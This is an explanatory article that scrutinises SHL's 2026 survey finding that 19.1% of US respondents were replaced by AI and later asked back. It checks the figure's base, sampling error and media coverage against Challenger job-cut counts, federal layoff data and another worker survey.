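# SHL's October 2026 survey of US workers replaced by AI and asked back

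## The company, the survey and the job cuts behind it

On 29 October 2026 SHL, which sells tests and other tools for assessing job applicants and employees, published a survey of workers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Among the US respondents, 19.1% said that their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. This figure needs checking because, applied to the whole US workforce, it would mean tens of millions of people, while employers gave AI as a reason for only 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026. It also relies on self-reports from an online questionnaire, and SHL could sell its tools to employers who fear they let the wrong people go.

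Respondents answered the questions in June and July 2026, about three months before SHL released the results in a report called *Talent Mobility at Work in 2026*. The survey therefore doesn't capture job losses to AI, or requests to come back, from August onward. The HR trade press covered the report on the day of release. Fortune followed on 9 November with Joshua Hong's article *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026), which gave the 19.1% figure and presented it as an early sign that some companies are finding the limits of replacing people with AI.

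### SHL and what it sells

SHL sells employers skills tests and job simulations, along with data meant to help managers decide whom to hire, train, promote or move. One of its products is called SHL Talent Mobility Solution, and the 2026 report has nearly the same name. "Talent mobility" is the HR term for filling a role by moving someone who already works for the organisation.

SHL's interpretation of its results closely matches what it sells. Lucy Beaumont, SHL's global senior vice president of product and design, told the trade press that most organisations lack a reliable, objective measure of what their workers can do, so their decisions about AI become guesswork. Tilo (2026), in *AI rebounding will cost more*, quotes Beaumont's recommendation to base these decisions on "reliable talent intelligence rather than assumption". SHL's earlier survey report, *AI at Work in 2025* (2025), ends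 by describing the company in almost the same words, as a provider of "trusted Talent Intelligence". That report also advises employers to rely less on résumés and more on validated skills assessments, and links to SHL's assessment products.

SHL's conflict of interest does not make the 19.1% wrong. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), a blog post that raises the same conflict, treats it as a reason to read the survey alongside independent data, which seems right. SHL commissioned Propeller Insights, a market research firm in Los Angeles, to run the survey and collect the answers. A sponsor's interest could more easily influence which questions are asked, which results go into the press release, and how they are explained.

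Beaumont's explanation is more doubtful than the percentage. Beaumont says that the AI fails to deliver, the gap becomes obvious, and the business rehires the same experts "at a far greater cost". Workers can report that a former employer asked them back, but most can't know whether the software missed its targets or what the episode cost the company, so a survey of workers is weak evidence for either claim.

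### What SHL means by "AI rebounding"

SHL calls the experience "AI rebounding" but defines it loosely. Beaumont says it follows when an employer hands a job to AI without first having "genuinely assessed the human capability inside it". This is more a diagnosis than a definition because it includes a cause. It would not cover an employer that assessed its staff carefully, cut some of them, and then needed them again because orders doubled.

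Hong reports that respondents said AI had personally replaced them and that they had later been asked to return to their jobs. On that reading, "AI rebounding" in the survey means that an employer replaces a worker with AI and later asks the same worker to come back, whether or not the worker agrees.

Some accounts define AI rebounding more narrowly, as a completed return. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026), SHL's report defines it as replaced employees going back to the same job. Tilo likewise describes it as the rehiring of staff whom AI had replaced. If many people decline or pay talks fail, there will be more invitations than rehires, and only rehires would show up in an employer's payroll. The reported result supports only the wider sense, an invitation to return, so that sense is safer to use.

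### The 2025 survey, and three terms for reading the new one

SHL had surveyed US workers about AI once before, in October 2025, also through Propeller Insights. That survey had 1,009 respondents and dealt mostly with hiring and trust. Of the respondents, 54.6% would agree to an interview with an AI agent, 56.4% wanted only humans to review their job applications, and 67.1% believed that AI was reducing the number of job openings. SHL (2025) led its press release with the finding that an interview with an AI agent would change how 74% of respondents saw the company. That total appears to combine the 36.9% who would find the company impersonal or uncaring, the 14.9% who would turn the job down, and the 22.8% who would think better of the company, seeing it as innovative and forward-thinking. SHL described the feelings as mixed in the release but put "trust gap" in the headline, although almost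 a third of the people counted in the 74% had given the favourable answer.

In its 2025 report, SHL printed the number of people beside most percentages and briefly described its method, so the report can also help explain three terms that often come up with the 2026 finding.

SHL wrote that nine in ten US workers were asked about their skills in job interviews during 2025, and gave the exact result as 88.6%, or 381 people. Since 381 is 88.6% of 430, the *base* of the percentage (the group it is calculated from) must be about 430 people, presumably those who had been looking for work. The same 381 people are 38% of all 1,009 respondents. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who does not know the base cannot tell which group a percentage describes.

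The press release also places percentages of different groups side by side. It reports that 27% of US workers fully trust their employer to use AI responsibly and that 59% believe AI makes bias worse. The counts in the full report show that the first figure is a share of 615 people and the second a share of all 1,009. The term "US workers" only loosely describes the larger group, since SHL lists students, homemakers and retirees among the respondents, though the press release refers to "working adults".

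An *opt-in online panel* is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. The research firm sends members a questionnaire and stops when it has enough answers, which is fast and cheap. The alternative is to draw people at random from the whole population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection, including people who would never volunteer. SHL says its 2025 sample came from a "nationally representative panel" that reflected workforce demographics. It does not say how people joined, but commercial panels of this kind normally consist of volunteers. "Representative" here usually means that the mix of ages, sexes and regions resembles the country's. Matching on demographics does not correct for differences in how people of the same age and region answer surveys.

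*Sampling error* is the uncertainty that comes from asking some people instead of everyone. If a researcher draws *n* people at random and a share *p* of them give a certain answer, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and about 95 of every 100 samples drawn in this way would give a result within that distance of the true share. The margin is widest when *p* is one half. For 1,009 people it is then 3.1 percentage points, and for a subgroup of 430 it is 4.7. SHL stated a margin of 5% for the 2025 survey without showing a calculation, so its figure is more cautious than the formula requires for the full sample.

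The formula for the margin of error assumes a random sample. People still apply it to panels of volunteers, but the result reflects only chance variation in who answered. It does not account for differences between volunteers and everyone else, or for wrong answers caused by haste, a misread question or a wish to look good. SHL acknowledged part of this in 2025, when it noted that the responses were self-reported and open to social-desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

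### How Challenger counts job cuts blamed on AI

The United States has no official count of people replaced by AI. The number journalists cite most often comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help the people they lay off find new work. Every month the firm adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. An *AI-attributed job cut* is one for which the employer named AI as a reason, whether or not AI took over any of the work.

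Challenger counted 121,401 job cuts attributed to AI from January to October 2026, according to Hong, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. Blake (2026) reports in *List of companies laying off employees in December* that cuts for all reasons totaled 617,189 over the same ten months, so AI accounted for about a fifth of them.

Challenger's November report came out on 3 December. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put November's announced job cuts at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of these to AI, more than 16 times the number in October, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). This brings the number of cuts attributed to AI to 142,393 for the year so far and 214,218 since 2023.

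| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| August to October | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

The August to October row, calculated by subtracting one running total from another, shows how uneven the series is. Employers almost stopped citing AI as a reason for job cuts for three months, then resumed. Such jumps are easier to explain by the timing of a few large employers' announcements than by any change in what AI could do between October and November. The kind of employer also changed. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, pointed to consumer products makers and insurers, "not just technology companies", in comments that Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026)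 reprinted from The Hill.

All of these figures count planned cuts. Procter & Gamble, whose announcement is included in Blumenfeld's November report, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so some of the people affected by such a plan may keep their jobs for years. News reports often blur the difference between planned and completed cuts. The Hill, for example, wrote that employers "shed" 75,321 jobs in November, when they had announced that many cuts. The AI count also leaves out cuts that employers never announce or announce without mentioning AI.

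The reasons given for the cuts are also uncertain. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) cautions that the count reflects what employers put in their announcements and does not independently measure what caused each cut. An employer may cite AI when the real problem is weak sales. It may also sincerely cite AI before any AI system is doing the work. Nita Chhinzer, who teaches leadership and organizational management at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter that companies have been cutting staff pre-emptively, before AI had produced the savings they expected.

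SHL's survey has the same weakness. SmarterArticles points out that respondents who say AI replaced them are often repeating what their employer told them, and few of them could have checked. The survey draws on workers and the Challenger count on employers, but both depend on the employer's account of why the job ended.

SHL's respondents answered in June and July, so the November surge has no bearing on what they reported. The comparable Challenger figures run through the end of July. By then, the firm had counted 112,713 AI-attributed job cuts in 2026, or roughly 184,500 since it began tracking them separately in 2023.

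## Who was asked and what they answered

For SHL's 2026 survey, Propeller Insights questioned 2,036 employed people aged 18 or older online, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom. In the United States, 19.1% of respondents reported AI rebounding, compared with 13% in the United Kingdom and 16% overall. The split between the countries comes from SmarterArticles; the HR trade press gave only a total of more than 2,000.

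Unlike in 2025, SHL surveyed only people who had a job when they answered. "US workers" therefore describes the American respondents more accurately than it did a year earlier, though it is unclear from press coverage whether part-time, temporary and self-employed people counted as employed. A freelance designer who loses a client to an image generator and later hears from that client again has had an experience similar to that of an employee who is replaced and asked back.

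### What the questionnaire asked

AI rebounding was one subject in a longer questionnaire about careers. SHL had released other results from it two weeks earlier, and Tilo (2026), in *Is HR overlooking eager workers waiting for opportunities?*, reported them on 15 October without mentioning AI rebounding. Those results were about moves inside a company. For example, 84% of workers wanted their employer to show them internal openings that suited their skills, and 31% said that managers who didn't want to lose good people stood in the way of a move. If Propeller Insights invited people to a survey about careers in general, those who had lost a job to AI had no special reason to take part, so they may be less overrepresented than they would be in a survey advertised as being about AI layoffs.

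Neither Fortune nor the HR trade press printed the exact question about AI rebounding, and the paraphrases differ. Hong mentions only replacement by AI, but SmarterArticles describes respondents as having been "laid off or replaced by AI" before the same employer asked them back. If SHL's question contained those words, some people may have taken it to cover any layoff. US employers in manufacturing, construction and hospitality often lay workers off in a slow season and call them back when business picks up. A hotel worker with that history could have answered yes even though AI played no part.

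The paraphrases also don't specify the time period. A question about a worker's whole career would include older cases that a question about the past year would leave out. It is also unclear whether "replaced" had to mean losing the job. For example, a company might buy translation software, move a translator to another team, and reverse the move six months later. People in that position would differ on whether AI had replaced them.

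Answer options can change a result as much as the question can, as two other results from the survey illustrate. Tilo reports that 82% of respondents were open to retraining for a different role, but SmarterArticles reports that only 47% would rather retrain for something different than lose their job if AI significantly changed their role. Most people would presumably choose retraining over unemployment, so the 47% makes sense only if respondents had other choices, such as staying in the altered role. It would help to know whether people answered the rebounding question with yes or no or picked from a list, and whether the list had an option for people who had been replaced by AI and not called back. Without that option, some of them might have picked the nearest one.

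The coverage also omits three details about how Propeller Insights ran the survey:

- The source of the respondents, probably an opt-in panel. Panels differ in how they recruit and pay their members.
- Any weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample's mix of ages, sexes or regions matches the country's.
- Any quality checks, such as removing people who answer implausibly fast, take the survey twice, or fail a test question that tells them which answer to choose.

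Anyone relying on the 19.1% should check SHL's full report for these details and the exact wording, and ask SHL for anything missing.

### From percentages to people

Unless SHL weighted the answers, 19.1% of the 1,029 people in the US sample is exactly 197 people, since 196 would round to 19.0% and 198 to 19.2%. The British percentage has no decimal place, so it could represent anywhere from 126 to 135 people, and 131 is the closest match. With 131, the two groups total 328 people, or 16.1% of the whole sample, which agrees with the 16% that SHL reported.

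| Sample | People asked | Replaced and asked back | Number of people | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,029 | 19.1% | 197 | ±2.4 points |
| United Kingdom | 1,007 | 13% | about 131 | ±2.1 points |
| Both countries | 2,036 | 16% | about 328 | ±1.6 points |

The combined 16% describes the 2,036 people in the sample, but it is not an estimate for all American and British workers. Propeller Insights questioned about as many Britons as Americans, although the United States has nearly five times as many people in work. Weighting each country by its workforce would raise the combined share to about 18%.

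Among respondents aged 18 to 24, apparently in both countries, 24% reported the experience. The coverage doesn't give the size of this group. If the sample resembled the workforce, roughly one respondent in ten would be that age, or some 200 people, about 48 of whom would have reported the experience. The youngest workers had the highest share, which is a little surprising because they have had the least time to get a job, lose it to AI and hear from the employer again. Hong describes younger workers as especially vulnerable to losing jobs to AI, which could explain this, but careless answers could produce the same pattern.

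Another figure, 36%, has an unclear base. Canadian HR Reporter writes that 24% of younger workers had gone through AI rebounding, while 36% said it had happened to someone close to them. SmarterArticles pairs the figures the same way. Both sentences read as if the 36% is also a share of the 18-to-24 group, but both outlets may have followed the wording of SHL's press release.

The 36% could also be the share of all respondents who knew of AI rebounding only at second hand. Across the whole sample, 52% had come across it personally, through someone they knew, or by hearing of a case. Subtracting the 16% with first-hand experience leaves 36%. The match may be a coincidence, and the wording about "someone close" fits this reading poorly. Until someone checks the base in SHL's own tables, it is safer not to draw conclusions from the 36%.

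The 52%, or about 1,059 people, is weak evidence of how common the experience is, because thousands of people can hear about the same rehiring. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) describes one well-publicised case, in which Ford admitted in June 2026 that its automated quality systems had fallen short and that it had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers. Propeller Insights collected answers in June and July, so some respondents may have had Ford in mind.

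If anything, 52% looks low given the 16%. If 16% of workers really had gone through AI rebounding, and each respondent had three close friends or relatives with jobs, the chance that none of the three had gone through it would be 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or 59%. So 41% of respondents would know at least one such person. With five friends or relatives, 58% would. In the survey, of the 84% of respondents with no first-hand experience, only 43% (36% of all respondents) knew of a case in any way, including from the news.

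This check is rough because it treats the cases as randomly spread. Layoffs cluster in particular companies and occupations, and people don't always tell their friends why they lost a job. Still, the two results would be easier to reconcile if the true share with first-hand experience were below 16%.

### How much of this could be chance

The sampling error of the US figure follows from the formula for the margin of error, with *p* = 0.191 and *n* = 1,029:

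1. Multiply the share who said yes by the share who didn't: 0.191 × 0.809 = 0.1545.
2. Divide by the number of people: 0.1545 / 1,029 = 0.000150.
3. Take the square root, which gives 0.01225, or about 1.2 percentage points. Statisticians call this the standard error.
4. Multiply by 1.96, which gives 0.024, or 2.4 points.

If Propeller Insights had drawn its respondents at random, the true US share would therefore probably lie between 16.7% and 21.5%. The same calculation for the United Kingdom gives a margin of error of 2.1 points and a range of 10.9% to 15.1%.

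The gap between the countries is 6.1 points. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two national standard errors squared, √(1.225² + 1.060²) = 1.62 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.2 points, so the true gap would probably lie between 2.9 and 9.3 points. If the two countries had the same true share, random samples of this size would show a gap this large about once in 5,000 attempts. Rounding could account for some of the gap, but even with 135 Britons, the highest count that rounds to 13%, the chance would be about one in 2,000.

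Weighting would widen the margins of error, because counting some answers more heavily makes the result depend on fewer people. But chance would be a good explanation of the gap only if weighting more than tripled the variance (the square of the standard error), which rarely happens in a national survey. The 18-to-24 group also stands out, though with less certainty. With 200 people in that group, the margin would be about 6 points, for a range of 18% to 30%, compared with about 15% among all older respondents.

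Even a gap too large to be chance may come from how the survey was done, not from a real difference between the countries. Propeller Insights may have used different panels in each country, and their members may differ in how carefully they answer. The wording could matter too, since "laid off" is everyday American English, while British workers more often say "made redundant". A real difference is also plausible, because US employers can generally dismiss people with less notice and procedure, which makes it easier to cut a job in the hope that AI will do it and then reverse the decision.

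These margins assume random selection, but members of an opt-in panel may differ from other workers in ways that affect the result. People who have recently lost a job have a reason to sign up for paid surveys, and people who spend the working day online may be more likely both to join a panel and to work for an employer that is trying out AI. Either tendency would push the 19.1% up. Surveying ten times as many Americans from the same panel would shrink the margin from 2.4 points to 0.8, but it would not correct either bias.

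The margin of error doesn't account for wrong answers either. If 50 of the 197 Americans had misread the question, the correct share would be 14.3%, well below the bottom of the range, but the formula would still have given a margin of 2.4 points.

### People out of work, and people who never went back

Propeller Insights questioned only people who were employed in June and July. The sample therefore omits people who lost a job to AI and had not found another, whether they never heard from the employer again or turned down a request to return.

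Including unemployed people would probably change the 19.1% only slightly. Suppose that five in every 100 Americans who have a job or want one are unemployed. The share for the whole group would be 18.1% if none of the five had had the experience SHL asked about, and 19.8% if a third of them had.

The omission matters much more for learning what happens to people after AI takes over their jobs. The sample can include workers who accepted an invitation to return, because they are employed again, but not those still out of work and waiting for a call. It therefore probably overrepresents people whose employers changed course among those who lost jobs to AI. The coverage also doesn't report how many respondents lost a job to AI and were never asked to return, which a reader would need to work out how often employers ask people back.

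Of those asked back in the two countries, 51% wanted a substantial raise, 42% written job security and 40% openness about AI. The coverage doesn't report how many went back, whether or not they got what they wanted. Even if every answer is accurate, 19.1% is therefore an upper limit on the share of American respondents who returned at their employer's request.

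## One in five of whom: how news reports stated the finding

Fortune's article gave the survey's main percentage as a share of two different groups. In the text, Hong reports that 19.1% of all American respondents said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them to return. The headline begins "Nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI are being asked back", which makes the figure a share of only the workers AI had replaced. Other news reports use one version or the other, and some use both.

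### How far apart the two readings are

If 19.1% is a share of all workers (the all-workers reading), then out of every 1,000 American workers, employers replaced 191 with AI and later asked them to come back. If it is a share of replaced workers (the replaced-workers reading), the number asked back depends on how many workers AI replaced. For example, if AI replaced 30 of the 1,000, employers asked about 6 to come back (19.1% of 30 is 5.7). The all-workers reading gives more than 30 times as many.

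The 30 is only an illustration, so the table tries other numbers too.

| Replaced by AI, out of 1,000 workers | Asked back, all-workers reading | Asked back, replaced-workers reading |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | impossible | 6 |
| 191 | 191 (every one of them) | 36 |
| 300 | 191 (64% of them) | 57 |
| 1,000 | 191 (19.1% of them) | 191 |

The first row is impossible under the all-workers reading because employers can't ask back 191 replaced workers if they replaced only 30. That reading therefore implies that AI has replaced at least 19.1% of workers, while the replaced-workers reading could be true even if AI had replaced hardly anyone. The two readings give the same number of workers asked back only if AI has replaced every worker.

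If the 19.1% is a share of all workers surveyed, the survey does not show how likely someone who loses a job to AI is to be asked back. Among respondents replaced by AI, the share asked back could be anywhere from just over 19.1% to 100%, depending on how many others were replaced and not asked back. Fortune's headline, however, appears to put a replaced worker's chance of being asked back at about one in five.

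### Which reading the wording supports

The published wording supports reading the one-in-five figure as a share of all US workers surveyed. Hong's article describes the group as "American respondents" and opens by saying that nearly one in five US workers reported the experience. SmarterArticles also says it happened to nearly one in five workers in the American half of the sample.

Another survey result suggests that the 16% with first-hand experience are a share of the whole sample. The 52% of the sample who had come across AI rebounding include people who had only heard of a case, so SHL must have put at least part of the question to people whom AI had never replaced. A 16% share of the whole sample would fit within that 52%. If the 16% were a share of replaced workers only, SHL would have had to switch to a much smaller base for one part of the same result, and none of the coverage mentions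 a switch.

The replaced-workers reading is easier to believe because it doesn't require AI to have replaced a fifth of the workforce. A careful reader might even assume that the headline corrects the text. But an implausible result is a reason to doubt the answers people gave, and it doesn't change who answered. SHL's own tables should show how many people each percentage is based on, which would settle the matter.

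### How the figure changed from report to report

On 29 October, the day SHL released its report, Tilo left out the 19.1% in Human Resources Director. The article led with a forecast from the research firm Gartner that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the employees they replaced with AI. Gartner's 30% is a share of replaced workers, but SHL's 19.1% has a different base, so readers can't combine the two to conclude that employers have already asked back 19% of replaced workers and will reach 30% in three years.

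The replaced-workers reading had appeared by 2 November, a week before Fortune's article, in Edison's *The AI Layoff Experiment Is Backfiring*, published by the technology site Gadget Review. Its summary for search engines and social media gives 19% as the share of "U.S. workers replaced by AI" whose employers asked them to return. The summary also states that most of them demanded job guarantees, when the share was 42%. The subheading on the page uses the all-workers reading, roughly one in five US workers, but states that they were rehired rather than asked to return. It also states that most of them demanded higher pay to return, although rehired workers would already be back.

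SHL's press release may explain why two writers used the same wording. The link to it in Hong's article contains the words "workers replaced by AI would demand higher pay", presumably taken from the release's headline. That phrase is accurate without a number, but adding "nearly 20% of" in front of it turns the figure into a percentage of replaced workers.

Canadian HR Reporter, on 4 November, also omitted the 19.1%. It led with the 24% for younger workers and added only that Americans reported more experience of AI rebounding than Britons did. Two days later, the news agency pressetext wrote about companies instead of workers. *Unternehmen bereuen Entlassungen wegen KI* ("Companies regret layoffs over AI") opens by saying that "many companies" are rethinking and asking the people they dismissed to come back. A survey of workers can't show that companies regret the layoffs, or how many companies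 asked people back, because several respondents may have worked for the same large employer.

Fortune's article came out on 9 November, and reports in other languages followed the next day. The Ukrainian site InternetUA ran a story from the news outlet zn.ua that cites Fortune and repeats the mismatch. Its headline, *Майже кожен п’ятий американець, якого замінив ШІ, отримав пропозицію повернутися* (2026), means "Almost every fifth American whom AI replaced received an offer to return". The first sentence repeats this, but the next paragraph gives the figure as 19.1% of American respondents. The opening appears to come from Fortune's headline and the details from its text. In India, the summary of Mathrubhumi's Malayalam report *AI സ്വാധീനം* (2026) gives the figure as one in five US employees, which is the all-workers reading. The report's headline adds that the trend is widespread in both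 countries.

The reports in the table below also differ on which group the pay demand figure describes, though all of them draw on the same SHL research, in which 51% wanted a substantial raise.

| Report | Date | The US figure is a share of | The pay demand is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilo | 29 October | (figure omitted) | employees replaced by AI |
| Edison | 2 November | replaced workers in the summary, US workers in the subheading | people let go and rehired |
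| Canadian HR Reporter | 4 November | (figure omitted) | workers |
| Hong | 9 November | replaced workers in the headline, respondents in the text | "returnees" |
| InternetUA | 10 November | replaced workers in the headline, respondents further down | people who agreed to return |
| SmarterArticles | 21 November | respondents | people replaced and asked back |

These groups differ greatly in size. About 328 respondents in the two countries had been asked back, and fewer may have agreed to return. AI had replaced at least 328, but the total is unknown. "Workers" could mean all 2,036 respondents. SmarterArticles bases its own calculations on the people who had been asked back, and Hong probably means the same group by "returnees".

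Even so, the word "would" in SHL's apparent headline leaves open the possibility that SHL asked everyone surveyed a hypothetical question, such as what they would want if AI replaced them and their employer then asked them back. The 51% would then come from a much larger group, with a sampling error of 2.2 points instead of 5.4, but most of those people would be guessing about a situation they had never faced.

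### What else Fortune reported

Hong also supports the article's argument about the limits of AI with a July survey and two company examples. In the survey, by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% of US hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI said they later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. The company examples are Ford, with its veteran engineers, and Klarna, a Swedish payments company that resumed recruiting people for customer service.

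All three bear on whether employers need people again after relying on AI, but none shows how often an employer asks the same person back, which SHL measured. Robert Half counted managers whose organisations had reinstated roles, whoever filled them, and Klarna recruited staff without necessarily recalling anyone. Robert Half's 32% and SHL's 19.1% are also percentages of different groups. Robert Half's leaves out every manager whose organisation hadn't cut jobs because of AI, while SHL's includes workers whom AI never affected. Hong nonetheless introduces the Robert Half result with "Similarly", and the two percentages do look close.

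Hong did some original reporting on Klarna. A company spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna needed human agents for complex and sensitive cases and had directly hired only a "small number" of highly skilled people, which makes it a weaker example of a reversal than it first appears. The article is less careful about Ford. It dates all the hiring and promotion to June 2026, whereas SmarterArticles spreads it over the preceding three years.

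Hong then writes that "despite the rise of AI rebounding", the number of companies blaming AI for job cuts has grown substantially, but supports this with Challenger's totals, which count jobs, not companies. Hong gives no figures for the "rise" of AI rebounding. To show a rise, SHL would need to have asked the same question at least twice, and Hong cites only one survey.

The Associated Press was more cautious on the day SHL released its results. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, quoted SHL's Lucy Beaumont several times but used no percentage from the survey. Bussewitz wrote that such reversals happen often enough to have earned the nickname "AI boomerang", but that it "is hard to know" how common they are. One reason, according to Beaumont, is that companies don't always publicise a change of course, especially if shareholders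 liked the original cuts.

Bussewitz may have seen the 19.1% and decided not to use it, or may have interviewed Beaumont before the figure was available. The AP story describes job cuts that affect tens of thousands of people and that employers "occasionally" reverse. Its readers would picture something far rarer than something that happens to one worker in five.

### How to find the base of a percentage

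A reader can usually work out the base of a survey percentage from the news story, or from the report it links to:

1. Skip the headline and find the sentence that gives the most exact version of the figure. Rounded numbers such as "nearly 20%" tend to sit in headlines and opening lines, where the wording is loosest. The words after "of" in the exact version are the best clue to the base.
2. Rewrite the sentence as "Out of every 1,000 ___, this many said ___." If two different groups could fill the first blank, do the sum for both. When the answers are as far apart as 191 and 6, the story can't safely be repeated until the base is clear.
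3. If the source prints a number of people beside the percentage, divide that number by the percentage. SHL's 2025 report, for example, has one sentence in which 47.3% (291 people) of US employees had been encouraged to use AI at work, primarily for data analysis (59.8%, 174 people) and writing (50.2%, 146 people). Dividing 291 by 0.473 gives a base of 615. Dividing 174 by 0.598 gives 291, so the data-analysis figure covers only the people who had been encouraged to use AI.
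4. Without a number of people, look at other results from the same question. If some of the answers come from people outside the supposed base, as with the respondents who had only heard of AI rebounding, the base must be wider.
5. Open the full report or data tables and look for a line marked "Base" or "n =" near the result. If there isn't one, ask the survey's sponsor how many people were asked the question and how many gave that answer.

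Until SHL's tables confirm which group the "one in five" refers to, the safest way to report the finding is to describe the group in full as employed Americans who answered an online survey.

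## Comparing the result with other measures of job loss to AI

If SHL's 19.1% held for every employed American, employers would have replaced about 31.2 million people with AI and later asked them to return. This estimate uses the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of 163.6 million people in work in October 2026, from *The Employment Situation* (2026). SHL's sampling error gives a range of 27 million to 35 million. The official count includes 16- and 17-year-olds, whom SHL didn't survey, so a strict calculation would give a slightly lower number. Using November's figures would hardly change the result. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month while unemployment fell a little, so employment barely changed.

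### All layoffs, for any reason

The official layoff figures should include anyone whose employer dismissed them and gave their work to AI. The figures don't record AI as a cause, but they set an upper limit on the number of people dismissed this way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases them on a random sample of about 21,000 workplaces, which report each month how many people joined and left the payroll.

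The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) puts layoffs and discharges at 21.2 million in 2025. This broad category includes people fired for misconduct, seasonal workers whose season ended, and people sent home without pay for more than a week and then recalled. SHL's figure of 31 million would equal about a year and a half of all layoffs and discharges.

The period SHL asked about is unclear, so a longer one is fairer to its result. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which makes January 2023 a reasonable starting point. Layoffs and discharges averaged about 1.7 million a month in 2024 and 1.8 million in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 1.7 million for July 2026. At 1.7 million a month, the 43 months from January 2023 to July 2026 come to about 73 million. For SHL's result to hold for the whole country, about 43% of these job losses would have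 to be of people whom AI replaced and whose employers then wanted them back. The share would be higher if some people lost more than one job in that time, which is common in seasonal and low-paid work.

Unemployment figures allow another rough check. In October, 3.17 million people were unemployed because they had lost a job or finished a temporary one. If employers had replaced the 31 million at an even pace over the 43 months, they would have replaced about 727,000 a month. If each person was then out of work for three months, about 2.2 million of them would be unemployed at any given time, equal to 69% of the October figure. If they were out of work for only one month, the share would fall to 23%. That is less absurd, but it would still make being replaced by AI and then asked back one of the main causes of unemployment in the United States, even without counting workers who were replaced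 and not asked back.

The official figures also have gaps. The workplace survey excludes unincorporated self-employed people, including many freelancers, and transfers within the same workplace. It counts agency workers under the agency. It combines rehired and recalled workers with new hires in one total (63.0 million in 2025), so it doesn't measure how often employers take people back. The unemployment count excludes people who have stopped looking for work, and Rainey notes that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the past year. Even if AI had pushed out all 1 million, that would be far fewer than 31 million.

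### Announced cuts and quiet ones

Challenger counted 54,836 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2025 and another 112,713 from January to July 2026, the month SHL's survey ended. SHL's figure of 31 million is about 187 times the combined 167,549. Adding the cuts announced from August to November 2026 raises Challenger's total to 197,229, and SHL's figure is still 158 times as large.

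A ratio of 187 overstates the conflict, because Challenger's count misses most layoffs of every kind. According to Blumenfeld, Challenger recorded 1,170,821 announced cuts for all reasons in the first 11 months of 2025. At the year's average pace, employers laid off or discharged about 19.4 million people over those months, or 17 for every announced cut. In 2026 the ratio has been about 27 to one, because announcements fell by 41% and actual layoffs did not.

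If employers leave AI layoffs unannounced as often as other layoffs, the roughly 184,500 AI-attributed cuts that Challenger counted from 2023 to July 2026 would represent between 3.1 million AI layoffs (at 17 layoffs per announced cut) and 5.0 million (at 27). This probably overcorrects, because many layoffs in the official count are firings for cause or the end of seasonal work, which no employer would announce or attribute to AI. Even the higher estimate is only about a sixth of 31 million.

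Challenger may count too many people in another respect. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges and publishes guides to economic reports, cautions that the count doesn't distinguish layoffs from attrition, in which an employer leaves jobs empty as people quit or retire. An employer that shrinks its staff through attrition hasn't dismissed anyone it could ask back.

### Dixon's survey of workers

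Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned the survey that most resembles SHL's. The market research firm YouGov questioned 1,250 employed US adults online between 30 July and 4 August 2026, just after SHL's survey ended. Dixon described the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), about ten weeks before the magazine published its story on AI rebounding.

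The questionnaire had 25 questions, three of them about job changes since 2023. The job-loss question began "Since 2023, have you lost a job due to AI" and gave the automation of tasks in the respondent's previous job as an example. About 3% answered yes and 95% no. On each of the three questions, between 3% and 4% were not sure. Because of rounding, the answers can add up to slightly more than 100%.

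Gains from AI were more common than losses. About 6% had gotten a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data for AI systems, and about 9% had received a promotion they believed was related to AI. Dixon, a self-described AI pessimist, was surprised that so few people had lost jobs.

Three per cent of 1,250 is about 38 people. If they had been selected at random, the sampling error would be 0.9 points, for a range of 2.1% to 3.9%. Scaled up in the same way as SHL's result, 3% of employed Americans is 4.9 million people. That is about 27 times the AI-attributed cuts Challenger had counted by the end of July, but it is within the range produced by adjusting Challenger's count for quiet layoffs. It would also be about one in 15 of all layoffs and discharges since the start of 2023, which is a lot for such a new technology but not implausible.

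| Measure | Period | People or jobs | SHL's 31 million is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layoffs and discharges | 2025 | 21.2 million | 1.5 |
| Lost a job to AI (Dixon, scaled up) | January 2023 to early August 2026 | 4.9 million | 6 |
| Unemployed after losing a job or finishing a temporary one | October 2026 | 3.2 million | 10 |
| Announced job cuts attributed to AI (Challenger) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 167,549 | 187 |

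### Why the two surveys conflict

The people SHL counted should be a subset of those who lost a job to AI, so SHL's percentage should be no larger than Dixon's, but it is about six times as large. In a sample the size of SHL's American one, Dixon's 3% would be about 31 people. Even if their old employers had asked all 31 back, that would be far fewer than the 197 in SHL's survey.

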